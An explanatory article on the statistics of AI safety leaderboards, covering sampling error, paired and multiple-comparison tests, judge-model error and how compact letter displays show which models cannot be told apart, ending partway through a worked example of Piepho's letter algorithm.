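# Compact letter displays and ranked leaderboards for AI safety benchmarks: reporting which models cannot be told apart

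## What does a ranked safety leaderboard leave out?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts and a rule for deciding whether a language model's reply to each is safe. A model's safety score is the share of prompts on which it behaves safely, and the remaining share is its unsafe rate. Companies, universities and non-profit groups test many models on the same prompts and publish the results as a leaderboard, usually a numbered list with the best score at the top. Because the scores contain chance error, many models with neighbouring ranks have scores too close to tell apart. A compact letter display is a table that puts letters beside the models, so that two models share at least one letter exactly when a statistical test, corrected for the number of comparisons, found no significant difference between them.

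### From prompts to a score

HELM Safety, a fairly typical leaderboard from Stanford University, combines five existing benchmarks (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests, such as how to make a bomb. XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to "kill" a running process, so a model that refuses everything loses points. Replies on four of the five benchmarks need to be graded, and at this scale other language models do the grading. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each grade every reply, and the leaderboard averages their grades. It then ranks models by the mean of their five benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

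Other leaderboards test models differently. Scale Labs' *Fortress* uses expert-written prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, and each prompt has its own four to seven yes/no questions about the reply. Three judge models answer every question. A model's risk score is the average share of questions that get a majority "yes", so lower is better. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 private prompts in its official test, according to the consortium's *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*.

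A benchmark score is an estimate. A buyer or regulator wants to know how often a model would misbehave across all the prompts of a certain kind that people might write, but the benchmark contains only a sample of them. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the page with the AILuminate results, lists this sampling as a source of uncertainty, along with mistakes by the judging models and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt from one run to another.

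The judges make a substantial number of mistakes. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), language models acting as safety judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time, and every judge fell below 60% on prompts about self-harm. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that pairs of judges agreed with each other on only 63% to 88% of items. Rewording the written policy that a judge applies changed the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items.

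Some judge error cancels out in a comparison, since a judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change their order. But Kaiyom and colleagues found an error that affects some models more than others. When they tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, it graded only about 73% of the replies that one weak model, DBRX, had given to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Claude often refused to grade the harmful replies, and refusals like these leave the most grades missing for the models that give the most harmful replies.

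### How far chance moves a score

For the part of the error that comes from sampling prompts, there is a standard formula. If a model's true unsafe rate is p and the benchmark has n independently drawn prompts, the measured rate will typically miss the truth by about one standard error:

√( p(1 − p) / n )

If 5% of responses to 500 prompts are unsafe, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point. About 95% of samples give a rate within two standard errors of the true rate, so a measured 5% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 7%. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. At the same unsafe rate, it is 2.2 points with 100 prompts and 0.2 points with 12,000.

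The formula fails for the best models, and safety leaderboards are getting crowded at the top. If a model gives no unsafe replies, the formula gives an error of zero. Yet a model that replies unsafely to 3% of such prompts would still give no unsafe replies to 100 of them about one time in twenty. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue entry for the HELM Safety data, lists 81 models on the benchmark's 100 prompts and marks it as saturated, meaning that scores have clustered near the maximum.

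### Testing whether two models differ

Suppose model A gives 25 unsafe replies to 500 prompts (5%) and model B gives 40 (8%). A hypothesis test assumes that the two true rates are equal and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.054 here. The evaluator sets an error rate beforehand, called alpha and usually 0.05, and calls the difference significant only if the p-value is below it. At that alpha, the difference between A and B falls just short of significance, but a ranked leaderboard would still place A above B, quite possibly with several other models in between.

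Missing the threshold does not make A and B equally safe. The test may have lacked power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. If the true rates are 5% and 8%, then 500 prompts per model will reveal the gap only about half the time, while 2,000 prompts would do it about 97% of the time. (Both figures treat the two models' replies as independent samples. A test that uses the fact that both models answered the same prompts can do better.)

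Published evaluations are often much smaller than that. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* put 20 prompts to each of five chatbots and found unsafe rates from 5% to 15%, which is one to three unsafe replies per chatbot. No pair differed significantly. With 53 prompts, *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* found safe rates from 62.3% for DeepSeek to 90.6% for Gemini. Only those two differed significantly, and the gap of almost 21 points between Gemini and Doubao was not significant. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* detected no difference among five chatbots and warned readers against taking that result as evidence of equal safety.

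Comparing more models also produces more false differences by chance. M models make M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 models give 45 pairs, 20 give 190 and 100 give 4,950. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) reports mean safety scores from 52.4% to 86.2%. If 20 models were all equally safe, testing all 190 pairs with alpha at 0.05 would still produce nine or ten "significant" differences on average, because each test would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. This is the multiple-comparison problem. The remedy is to require stronger evidence for each pair, which limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false finding among all the comparisons.

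Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusion. *Enhancing medical education with AI* compared the accuracy of seven models on radiology questions, which makes 21 pairs. Claude was more accurate than Gemini (p = 0.011) and Copilot (p = 0.018). Either difference would have been significant as the only comparison, but neither met the corrected threshold of 0.0024.

### What a rank asserts

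A ranking of 20 models amounts to 190 statements that one model is safer than another. It cannot show that some of these statements are less certain than others, or that a pair is undecided.

Leaderboards sometimes give different ranks to models with the same published score. On 11 November 2025, *Lamb-Bench*, the company Superagent's test of resistance to attack, data protection and factual accuracy, gave gpt-oss-120b, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same score of 81 out of 100 but ranked them third, fourth and fifth. It also gave different ranks to models tied on 79 and on 78. The order may reflect unrounded scores, but the page shows no unrounded scores, number of tests or margin of error. Superagent offers the table as help in choosing the safest model for a product, but the published scores give a buyer no reason to choose the third model over the fifth.

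Three days earlier, the same three models ranked second, third and fourth on Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI*. Their scores had not changed since then, but GPT-4o had joined the list with 87 points and moved them all down. On Princeton HAL's *Safety on GAIA*, a leaderboard for AI agents, the rows numbered 1 to 9 all show a safety score of 1.00.

A ranking also omits how far apart the models are. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest in 2025, in which members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. In the results Gray Swan (2025) published, fourth and fifth place are 0.03 percentage points apart, with attackers succeeding in 2.41% of chats with GPT-4o and 2.44% of chats with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models in 19th and 20th place, also one rank apart, differ by 1.14 points.

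With close to 100,000 chats per model, those rates are much more precise than rates from a 500-prompt benchmark. But a simple test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.65 for the difference between fourth and fifth place, which is far from significant. The test also overstates the evidence for a difference, because it treats every chat as independent when the same people attacked the same models repeatedly. OpenAI's o3, in sixth place with 2.50%, entered late and had only 13,958 chats, so its 95% margin of error is about a quarter of a percentage point either way. That range includes every rate from fourth place to eighth.

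### What current boards print

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues observed in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) that leaderboards tend to show scores and ranks without indicating whether the differences are significant. This is true of most safety leaderboards, though they do not all fail in the same way.

HELM Safety ranks models by mean score. Kaiyom and colleagues named Claude 3.5 Sonnet the top model of the first release without giving a margin of error. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, also gave no intervals when it reproduced scores from the October 2025 release to two decimals: 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.91 for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

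The gap between GPT-5's average of 0.98 and Claude's 0.97 may well be a real difference. The differences on four of the five benchmarks cancel out, so the whole net gap comes from HarmBench, where GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude 0.92. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* lists 400 prompts for that test, and a six-point gap on that many prompts is hard to attribute to chance. The same 0.01 gap in the averages might mean nothing if it were spread over all five benchmarks. The printed averages look identical in both cases, so the reader has to calculate from the individual benchmark scores where the gap comes from.

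AILuminate grades systems instead of ranking them. MLCommons uses five grades, from Poor to Excellent, and its overview lists systems alphabetically within each grade, without scores. Most grades depend on how many violations a system has relative to a reference built from two small open models. A system with fewer than half as many violations as the reference gets a Very Good, one with 0.5 to 1.5 times as many gets a Good, and one with more than three times as many gets a Poor. MLCommons warns of "substantial uncertainty" on the page and again on its French-language board, but gives no interval for any grade. Two systems on either side of a cut-off get different grades even if their results are nearly the same.

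Scale AI comes closest to showing which models its data cannot tell apart. The September 2026 version of its Fortress leaderboard prints a ± interval beside almost every score and lets models share ranks. Risk scores of 8.24 ± 1.93 and 9.63 ± 2.11 are both ranked first, and the next six models are all ranked third. However, it is hard to tell what rule decides which models share a rank. In March 2026, o3 ranked third with a score of 16.01 ± 2.68. By September the same score ranked eighth, while an older table on the same page still listed o3 as joint first. Scale also doesn't use shared ranks everywhere. On the Scale Labs overview page, a visual reasoning leaderboard ranks 55.40 ± 4.20 first and 53.60 ± 4.10 second, although the intervals mostly overlap.

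Gray Swan gives each of its 22 models a separate rank and prints no intervals, but it does publish the number of successful attacks and the number of chats, so anyone can work out a rough standard error. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports the same counts for a later contest with 13 models. Outside safety, Arena, which compares chatbots, now prints a "rank spread" next to each rank, which runs from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow.

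None of these boards prints letters, and searches of arXiv and PubMed turn up no safety evaluation that does. The closest example is from dentistry and measures accuracy. *Bloom’s taxonomy-based comparison of artificial intelligence and dental students in restorative dentistry* compares three chatbots and a group of students on the same exam questions, and prints letters beside some of the results. On polymerization, the hardening of dental resins, ChatGPT 5 scored 77.8% and the students 77.9%, and both have the letter a. Copilot, with 98.6%, has b. Gemini 3, with 87.5%, has both letters because the statistical test could not separate it from Copilot or from ChatGPT 5, though it did separate those two from each other.

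## Which tests should decide whether two models differ?

The letters in a compact letter display summarise a set of pairwise comparisons, so a different test can give the same models different letters. Whoever builds the display has to decide how to test each pair of models and how to correct for testing all the pairs.

### Why overlapping error bars are a poor guide

An overlap between two models' 95% confidence intervals doesn't settle whether the models differ, though many readers conclude from it that the difference is not significant. Models A and B, for example, gave 25 and 40 unsafe replies to 500 prompts. A's interval runs from 3.1% to 6.9% and B's from 5.6% to 10.4%, so the two overlap, but that doesn't rule out a significant difference.

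Suppose both scores have the same standard error, s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s to either side of its score, so the two intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92s apart. But the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is only √2 × s, because the two errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at the same time. The difference is therefore significant at the 0.05 level once the gap reaches 1.96 × √2 × s, or about 2.77s. Any gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is significant even though the intervals overlap. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives the rule of thumb that p is about 0.01 when two intervals just touch, and rises to 0.05 when they overlap by about half the distance from a score to the end of its interval.

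The overlap check is too strict for a single pair, but it can be too lenient on a large leaderboard. With 20 models, the corrections described below can require a p-value under 0.00026, which for independent scores means a gap of about 5.2s. Two models whose scores differ by 4.5s can have clearly separate intervals and still not meet that threshold.

The check has another flaw, which matters more for safety leaderboards: it ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts.

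### Testing two models on the same prompts

Some prompts are harder to handle safely than others, and this tends to be true for every model. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by looking at the two models' replies to each prompt side by side. Suppose that A and B both failed on 20 of the 500 prompts:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 455 | 20 |
| **A unsafe** | 5 | 20 |

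Only the 25 discordant prompts, on which exactly one model failed, help show which model is safer. A failed on 5 of them and B on 20. Both models handled another 455 prompts safely and both failed on the remaining 20. If the models were equally safe, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each discordant prompt, as in a fair coin toss. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that 25 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 20, which is about 0.004. The earlier p-value of 0.054 came from a z-test for two independent proportions, which uses only the totals of 25 and 40 failures.

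Pairing helps here because A and B failed on many of the same prompts. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have shared only about two. The discordant prompts would then have split 23 to 38, and McNemar's test would have given a p-value of about 0.07.

The benefit of pairing varies a lot among real models. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version of the test to check whether compressing a model had damaged it. A compressed model mostly fails where the original does, and they estimate that treating the two scores as independent would typically overstate the error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. Pairing helped less in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which compared six different small models on 1,497 exam questions. It cut the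 standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction with or without pairing. In Contreras's evaluation of 20 models, the result does depend on pairing, as a later section shows.

A paired test needs the verdict on every prompt. When a leaderboard publishes only totals, outsiders can't run one. Ackerman and colleagues built software that picks the test from the form of the data, as follows:

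| | Same prompts for both models | Different prompts, or totals only |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe/unsafe verdicts** | McNemar's test | z-test for two proportions |
| **Scores on a scale** | paired t-test | Welch's t-test |

McNemar's test comes in several versions. The usual approximation squares the difference between the two discordant counts and divides by their sum, which gives 15²/25 = 9 here and a p-value of 0.003. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a more cautious approximation, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it and gives a p-value of 0.005. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant prompts and the cautious approximation for 25 or more.

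Such details rarely matter, except near the significance threshold. In one comparison in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the 95% interval was just above zero, which indicates a significant difference, but the exact test gave p = 0.0535, which does not. The paper reports both results, but a letter display can show only one, so the evaluator should choose the version of the test before seeing the results.

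### Correcting for the number of pairs

With 20 models, a p-value of 0.004 for A and B is much weaker evidence than it looks, because they are one pair out of 190. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

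Some safety evaluations don't make it clear whether they correct for multiple comparisons. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) compares seven models on how often they pass on scam web addresses, and draws an arrow from the safer model to the less safe one wherever McNemar's test gives p < 0.05. If the seven models were equally safe and the p-values were uncorrected, the 21 pairs would produce about one arrow on average.

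For 190 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/190, or about 0.00026. The difference between A and B is not significant at that threshold under either the z-test (p = 0.054) or McNemar's test (p = 0.004). With 25 discordant prompts, the split would have to be 3 to 22 or more lopsided to be significant under McNemar's test. Three other procedures are common, and letters can be assigned using any of them.

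#### Tukey's honestly significant difference

Tukey's procedure gives one smallest significant gap for all pairs:

HSD = q × √( MSE / n )

Here n is the number of prompts per model. MSE, the mean squared error, measures how much individual results vary after the differences between the models' averages are removed. The multiplier q comes from the distribution of the studentized range, which describes how far apart the highest and lowest of M averages will fall by chance if all M true averages are equal. No other pair can be further apart than these two, so a single threshold that they exceed by chance only 5% of the time keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%.

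The evaluator calculates the MSE, looks up q for the number of models, uses both to compute a threshold, and calls every pair with a gap above it significant. For 20 models and many prompts, q is 5.01. If the replies of all 20 models vary about as much as those of A and B, the MSE is about 0.061 and the threshold is 5.5 percentage points.

That calculation treats the models' results as independent. A repeated-measures analysis first removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder for every model. If every pair of models shares failures as much as A and B do, the MSE falls to about 0.025 and the threshold to 3.5 points. The three-point gap between A and B is below the threshold in both analyses.

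Tukey's procedure assumes that every model has the same number of results, errors are independent and roughly normal, and results vary equally for every model. Safety data tend to break the last assumption. The variance of a safe/unsafe verdict is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for a model with an unsafe rate of 1% and 0.16 for a model at 20%, about 16 times as much. The MSE averages these variances, so the common threshold is too high for pairs of very safe models and too low for pairs of unsafe ones. Mandujano Reyes notes that the procedure is exact only for balanced designs with independent, identically distributed errors, and recommends Holm's or Bonferroni's correction for an exact guarantee in other cases.

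#### Holm's step-down correction

Holm's procedure needs only the p-values, so it works with McNemar's test or any other valid test:

1. Test all m pairs and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. For 20 models this is 0.05/190.
3. If it is below the threshold, call that pair significant and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
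4. Stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold. That pair and all later ones are not significant.

Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate however the tests depend on each other, which is useful on a leaderboard because every model takes part in many of the comparisons. The Holm–Šidák version, the default in Ackerman and colleagues' software, has slightly looser thresholds and does not guarantee this control under every kind of dependence, although they say it does. The difference in thresholds is tiny in practice (at the first step for 190 pairs, 0.000270 for Holm–Šidák and 0.000263 for Holm).

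Chandrahas applied Holm's correction to the accuracy of nine models on MMLU, an exam benchmark with 14,042 questions. Only the totals were public, so the tests were unpaired. Of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks, three were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs. A z-test on the published accuracies gives these three p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029. They come last in the sorted list, where the thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first p-value is slightly above its threshold, so the procedure stops there and the third gap is not declared significant, although 0.029 is well below 0.05.

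#### Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the differences called significant. It also sorts the p-values, but it compares the k-th smallest with a threshold of k × α/m. It then finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and calls that pair and all pairs with smaller p-values significant. On the MMLU data, the last three thresholds are 0.047, 0.049 and 0.05, so the three gaps that Holm's procedure did not call significant would count as significant.

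The two procedures can set very different thresholds for a pair in the middle of the list. Holm's procedure accepts the A–B difference at p = 0.004 only if at least 178 of the other 189 pairs have smaller p-values and pass. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts it if 15 other pairs have smaller p-values. A leaderboard with a few very unsafe models will easily have that many, so comparisons with the worst models can help a close pair at the top reach significance.

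The choice of procedure changes what the letters mean. Suppose a display shows 100 pairs of models with no letter in common. With Tukey's or Holm's procedure, there is at least a 95% chance that none of those 100 separations is false. With Benjamini–Hochberg, about five may be false on average, and the display doesn't show which. The standard proof of that error rate requires independent tests or certain kinds of positive dependence, which comparisons among the same models don't strictly satisfy. Fewer models will share letters under Benjamini–Hochberg, but a buyer who cares about a particular pair gets a weaker assurance that the two differ. The caption should therefore name the procedure.

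### A recent significance matrix

AI companies and evaluators sometimes publish every pairwise test. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 160 accounting tasks that the company Mercor released in July 2026. The benchmark measures capability, not safety, but the statistical problem is the same. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and the leaderboard ranks nine models by the average share of checklist items they met. Benchek and colleagues ran a paired t-test on each of the 36 pairs of models, using the 156 to 160 tasks that both models had completed, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

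Of the 36 gaps, 34 remained significant. The exceptions were the 1.2-point gap between Muse Spark 1.1 in second place and GPT-5.6 Sol in third, and the 1.9-point gap between GLM 5.2 in fifth and Grok 4.5 in sixth.

Ten pairs of models have overlapping published 95% intervals, but the paired tests find a significant difference in eight of them. For instance, the intervals for Claude Fable 5 (52.7 to 60.2) and GPT-5.6 Sol (47.6 to 55.4) overlap, yet the five-point difference between the two models is significant even at a false discovery rate of 1%.

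Three more gaps between neighbours, including the one between first and second place, were only narrowly significant and would probably not remain so under Holm's correction. Their published significance levels imply p-values of about 0.009 or more, and the smallest of the three would need to be 0.01 or below for the procedure to continue. The leaderboard would then most likely have five undecided pairs of neighbours instead of two.

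### Unsafe rates near zero

Evaluators often overstate how much information their data contain, and the tests above do not correct for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Several features of safety benchmarks make this problem worse.

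Good models rarely fail, and the usual normal approximation is unreliable when failures are rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in simulations where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, averaged over true accuracies from 0 to 100%. The intervals are much less reliable near either end of that range. If a model's true unsafe rate is 3%, a 95% interval based on 100 prompts contains that rate only about 80% of the time. Bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the observed replies, also gives a perfect score an estimated error of zero, because any sample drawn from 100 safe replies is entirely safe.

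Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval for a single model. For zero failures in 100 prompts, both intervals run from about 0 to a little under 4%. For paired comparisons on small benchmarks, they recommend a Bayesian method because every other method they tried gave intervals that were too narrow.

McNemar's exact test makes no normal approximation, so it stays valid however rare the failures are. But it can't detect a difference without enough discordant prompts, which one model passes and the other fails. Even if the same model fails all of them, it takes 6 to get p below 0.05, and 13 to pass the first Holm threshold when comparing all pairs of 20 models. On a benchmark with 100 prompts, the difference between a model with no failures and one with 12 would not pass that threshold.

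### Prompts that come in families

Safety benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request, such as paraphrases, translations, or one question combined with different jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A model that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. If the 20 prompts on which only B failed were all rewordings of two requests, McNemar's test would still treat them as 20 independent pieces of evidence, although they would be closer to two.

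For families of equal size k, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation within a family. Suppose the 500 prompts form 50 families of 10, and the differences between A and B have a correlation of 0.2 within each family. The standard error of the gap then rises by two-thirds, and the p-value rises from 0.004 to about 0.07. In simulations, Mandujano Reyes found that standard errors that allowed for clustering were 1.4 to 2.1 times as large as those that ignored it.

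The usual remedy is to treat the family as the unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, and Chandrahas's library does the same for any clusters the user marks. A permutation test can also treat families as units by adding up the difference between two models within each family, randomly flipping the signs of these totals many times, and counting how often the overall gap is at least as large as the observed one. But with fewer than 13 families, this test can't pass the first Holm threshold for 20 models, for the same reason that McNemar's test needs 13 discordant prompts.

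A mixed model, which estimates the effects of models, families and prompts together, is another option, but it is easy to specify badly. Mandujano Reyes at first included a term for each question's subject area but none for the question itself, which lost nearly all the benefit of pairing. With the correct model, one of the three pairs that had been significant after Holm's correction no longer was, with p = 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. A small number of families remains a problem. In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, the standard correction for clustering still gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks.

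### Errors of the automated judge

All these tests treat the judge's verdicts as correct, but when unsafe replies are rare, even a good judge can distort the results. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies and misses 10% of unsafe ones. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% will have a measured rate of 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of its flagged replies will be false alarms. A model that is twice as unsafe, at 2%, will have a measured rate of 3.8%.

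Errors like these make real differences harder to detect even if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. If the judge scores one model more harshly, the test can show a difference that comes only from the judge's bias. Adding prompts makes this worse because the p-value shrinks while the bias stays the same.

The APEX-Accounting benchmark's judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on 97.1% of 1,687 checklist items. Benchek and colleagues concluded that its remaining errors were unlikely to affect the ranking much because they applied equally to all models, but their own figures leave some doubt. They checked 40 runs from each of three models. The precision and recall they report imply that the judge credited GPT-5.6 Sol with about 5% more items than the experts did, and was slightly too strict with the other two models. If this held for the whole benchmark, it would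 add about 2.5 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and the model's statistically significant lead over fourth place is only 3.7 points. Forty runs per model are too few to be sure, and they didn't check the fourth-placed model, but correcting for multiple comparisons would not detect this kind of error.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias. It mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing, but the advice also applies to safety leaderboards, where the human check should cover every model, or at least every model in a close comparison.

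With error rates from such a check, an evaluator can correct a measured unsafe rate:

true rate ≈ (measured rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

where f is the share of safe replies that the judge flags and m is the share of unsafe replies that it misses. But f and m are estimates too. If people check 200 safe replies and find that the judge flagged 2% of them, the standard error of f is about 1 percentage point, as large as the unsafe rate of a very good model. This error belongs in the comparison as well.

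Errors in human labels can also make a ranking unreliable. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) found that mistakes in the answer key had begun to decide the order of the models on a language benchmark where the best models score around 95%. Even after experts corrected the key, paired tests could not separate the top three model families. A safety benchmark on which the best models fail only a few percent of prompts is vulnerable to the same problem.

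### Several replies to one prompt

Kübler and colleagues point out that a model's answers to the same prompt can vary from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero, because rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the system is processing. Many evaluators therefore collect several replies to each prompt.

Sampling more replies to each prompt reduces the standard error, but by less than adding the same number of new prompts would. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies half the time to one prompt in ten and never to the others, so its overall unsafe rate is 5%. With one reply to each of 500 prompts, the standard error is 0.97 percentage points. With ten replies to each, it falls to 0.71 points, and no number of repeats could bring it below 0.67, because the benchmark still contains only 500 of the prompts that people might write. An evaluator who treated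 the 5,000 replies as independent would report a standard error of 0.31 points and find far too many significant differences.

The simplest correct method is to average the scores of the replies to each prompt and run a paired t-test on the averages. Benchek and colleagues did this with three runs per task. McNemar's test no longer applies, because each prompt now has a score between 0 and 1 instead of a single verdict.

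The right standard error also depends on what the leaderboard is meant to show. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (NIST, *New Report*). If only the exact questions matter, evaluators can make the error as small as they like by sampling more answers to each question. For the wider population, the choice of questions adds an error that repeated sampling can't remove. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the exact questions but not on the wider population.

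A developer who wants to know whether a new version does better on a fixed set of forbidden requests can use the narrower measure, but a buyer usually needs the wider one. The developer and the buyer could therefore see different letters for the same replies.

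## How does a compact letter display turn test results into letters?

An evaluator first tests every pair of models and records whether the two differ significantly. The letters depend only on these results, whichever test produced them.

### The two conditions

A set of letters is a correct display if it meets two conditions:

1. Every pair of models that is not significantly different shares at least one letter.
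2. No pair of models that is significantly different shares a letter.

A display has to satisfy both conditions at once, though either is easy to satisfy alone. Giving every model the letter "a" satisfies the first, and giving each model its own letter satisfies the second.

Take five hypothetical models with unsafe rates of 4% (A), 7% (B), 11% (C), 14% (D) and 21% (E), and suppose that the smallest significant gap is 6 percentage points for every pair. The ten comparisons then give this matrix, in which "yes" marks a significant difference:

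| | B (7%) | C (11%) | D (14%) | E (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A (4%)** | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **B (7%)** | | no | yes | yes |
| **C (11%)** | | | no | yes |
| **D (14%)** | | | | yes |

The method uses only the matrix as input. For these models, the output is A a, B ab, C bc, D c, E d, and a reader can rebuild all ten entries from it. A and B share the letter a, so their entry is "no", while A and C have no letter in common, so theirs is "yes". The display saves more space as the leaderboard grows. For 20 models, 20 short strings of letters replace 190 entries. Neither the matrix nor the letters include the p-values or the sizes of the gaps.

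Most software accepts p-values and builds the matrix from them. multcompView's *Letter summary of similarities and differences*, the manual page of a package for the statistical language R, explains that by default the package turns every number below 0.05 into a "yes" and every other number into a "no". scikit-posthocs' *scikit_posthocs.compact_letter_display* describes a Python function that works from a table of p-values in the same way. The 0.05 default is only right for p-values that the evaluator has already adjusted for the number of comparisons. (Under the Bonferroni correction, the adjusted p-value is the original one multiplied by the number of tests.) The software has no way to check whether p-values have been adjusted, so it will produce letters even from 190 uncorrected tests.

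The procedure assigns letters whether or not the numbers it is given are p-values. For example, the multcompView manual assigns letters to 43 American judges according to how far apart their ratings are. The manual calls the result "compact but undecipherable".

### From underlines to letters

Letter displays grew out of underlining, a simpler method in older textbooks on experimental design. These textbooks listed the treatments in order of their means, with a line under each set whose highest and lowest means did not differ significantly. *Re-engineering CLDs*, part of the documentation for another R package, emmeans, reproduces such a diagram with a control and four treatments, in the order trt1, ctrl, trt3, trt2, trt4. One line runs under trt1 and ctrl, and another under ctrl, trt3 and trt2. No line connects trt1 to trt3, so those two differ significantly. Treatment trt4 has no line under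 it, so it differs significantly from all the others.

Some programs printed letters but used them as lines. An example in *The ANOVA Procedure*, the manual of the commercial statistics program SAS, lists six strains in order of their means, with columns of letters beside them. The letter B appears beside the second and third strains and in the blank row between them, forming a vertical line.

A line cannot skip a treatment, so one that connects the first and third treatments in a ranking also passes under the second, even when the second differs significantly from one of them. SAS's *LSMEANS Statement* guarantees that its lines match the tests only when all the differences have the same variance, which it says is rarely true of the adjusted means that the command compares. When a line joins treatments that differ significantly, SAS lists those pairs in a note below the table.

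A March 2002 conference abstract, *Buchstabendarstellung für alle paarweisen multiplen Vergleiche* ("letter display for all pairwise multiple comparisons"), reported that letter displays were mostly available only for balanced data (equal numbers of observations) with a single error variance. This left out common situations such as comparing probabilities, which is what a comparison of unsafe rates does. Users in those situations got a long list of p-values instead, so many did no multiple comparisons at all.

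*An Algorithm for a Letter-Based Representation of All-Pairwise Comparisons* (Piepho, 2004) presents a method that produces letters for any pattern of pairwise results, whatever the data or the test. Piepho demonstrated it on an international wheat trial and a survey of fish catches. For balanced data with a common variance, the method reproduces the old lines.

### Insert and absorb

Piepho's algorithm begins by assuming that no two models differ, and then takes account of the significant pairs one at a time. It keeps a list of columns. Each column is a set of models that will carry the same letter. In the version in multcomp's *cld.R*, the source code of another widely used R package, the steps are:

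1. Put all the models in one column.
2. Take a significant pair and find every column that contains both models. Replace each such column with two copies, one without the first model and one without the second. (This is the "insert" step.)
3. Delete any column whose models all appear together in another column. (This is the "absorb" step.)
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining significant pair, then give each remaining column a letter.

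The five hypothetical models have seven significant pairs. Starting from the single column ABCDE, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Significant pair | Column split | Two copies | Deleted | Columns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | ABCDE | BCDE, ABDE | none | BCDE, ABDE |
| A and D | ABDE | BDE, ABE | BDE (inside BCDE) | BCDE, ABE |
| A and E | ABE | BE, AB | BE (inside BCDE) | BCDE, AB |
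| B and D | BCDE | CDE, BCE | none | CDE, BCE, AB |
| B and E | BCE | CE, BC | CE (inside CDE) | CDE, BC, AB |
| C and E | CDE | DE, CD | none | DE, CD, BC, AB |
| D and E | DE | E, D | D (inside CD) | E, CD, BC, AB |

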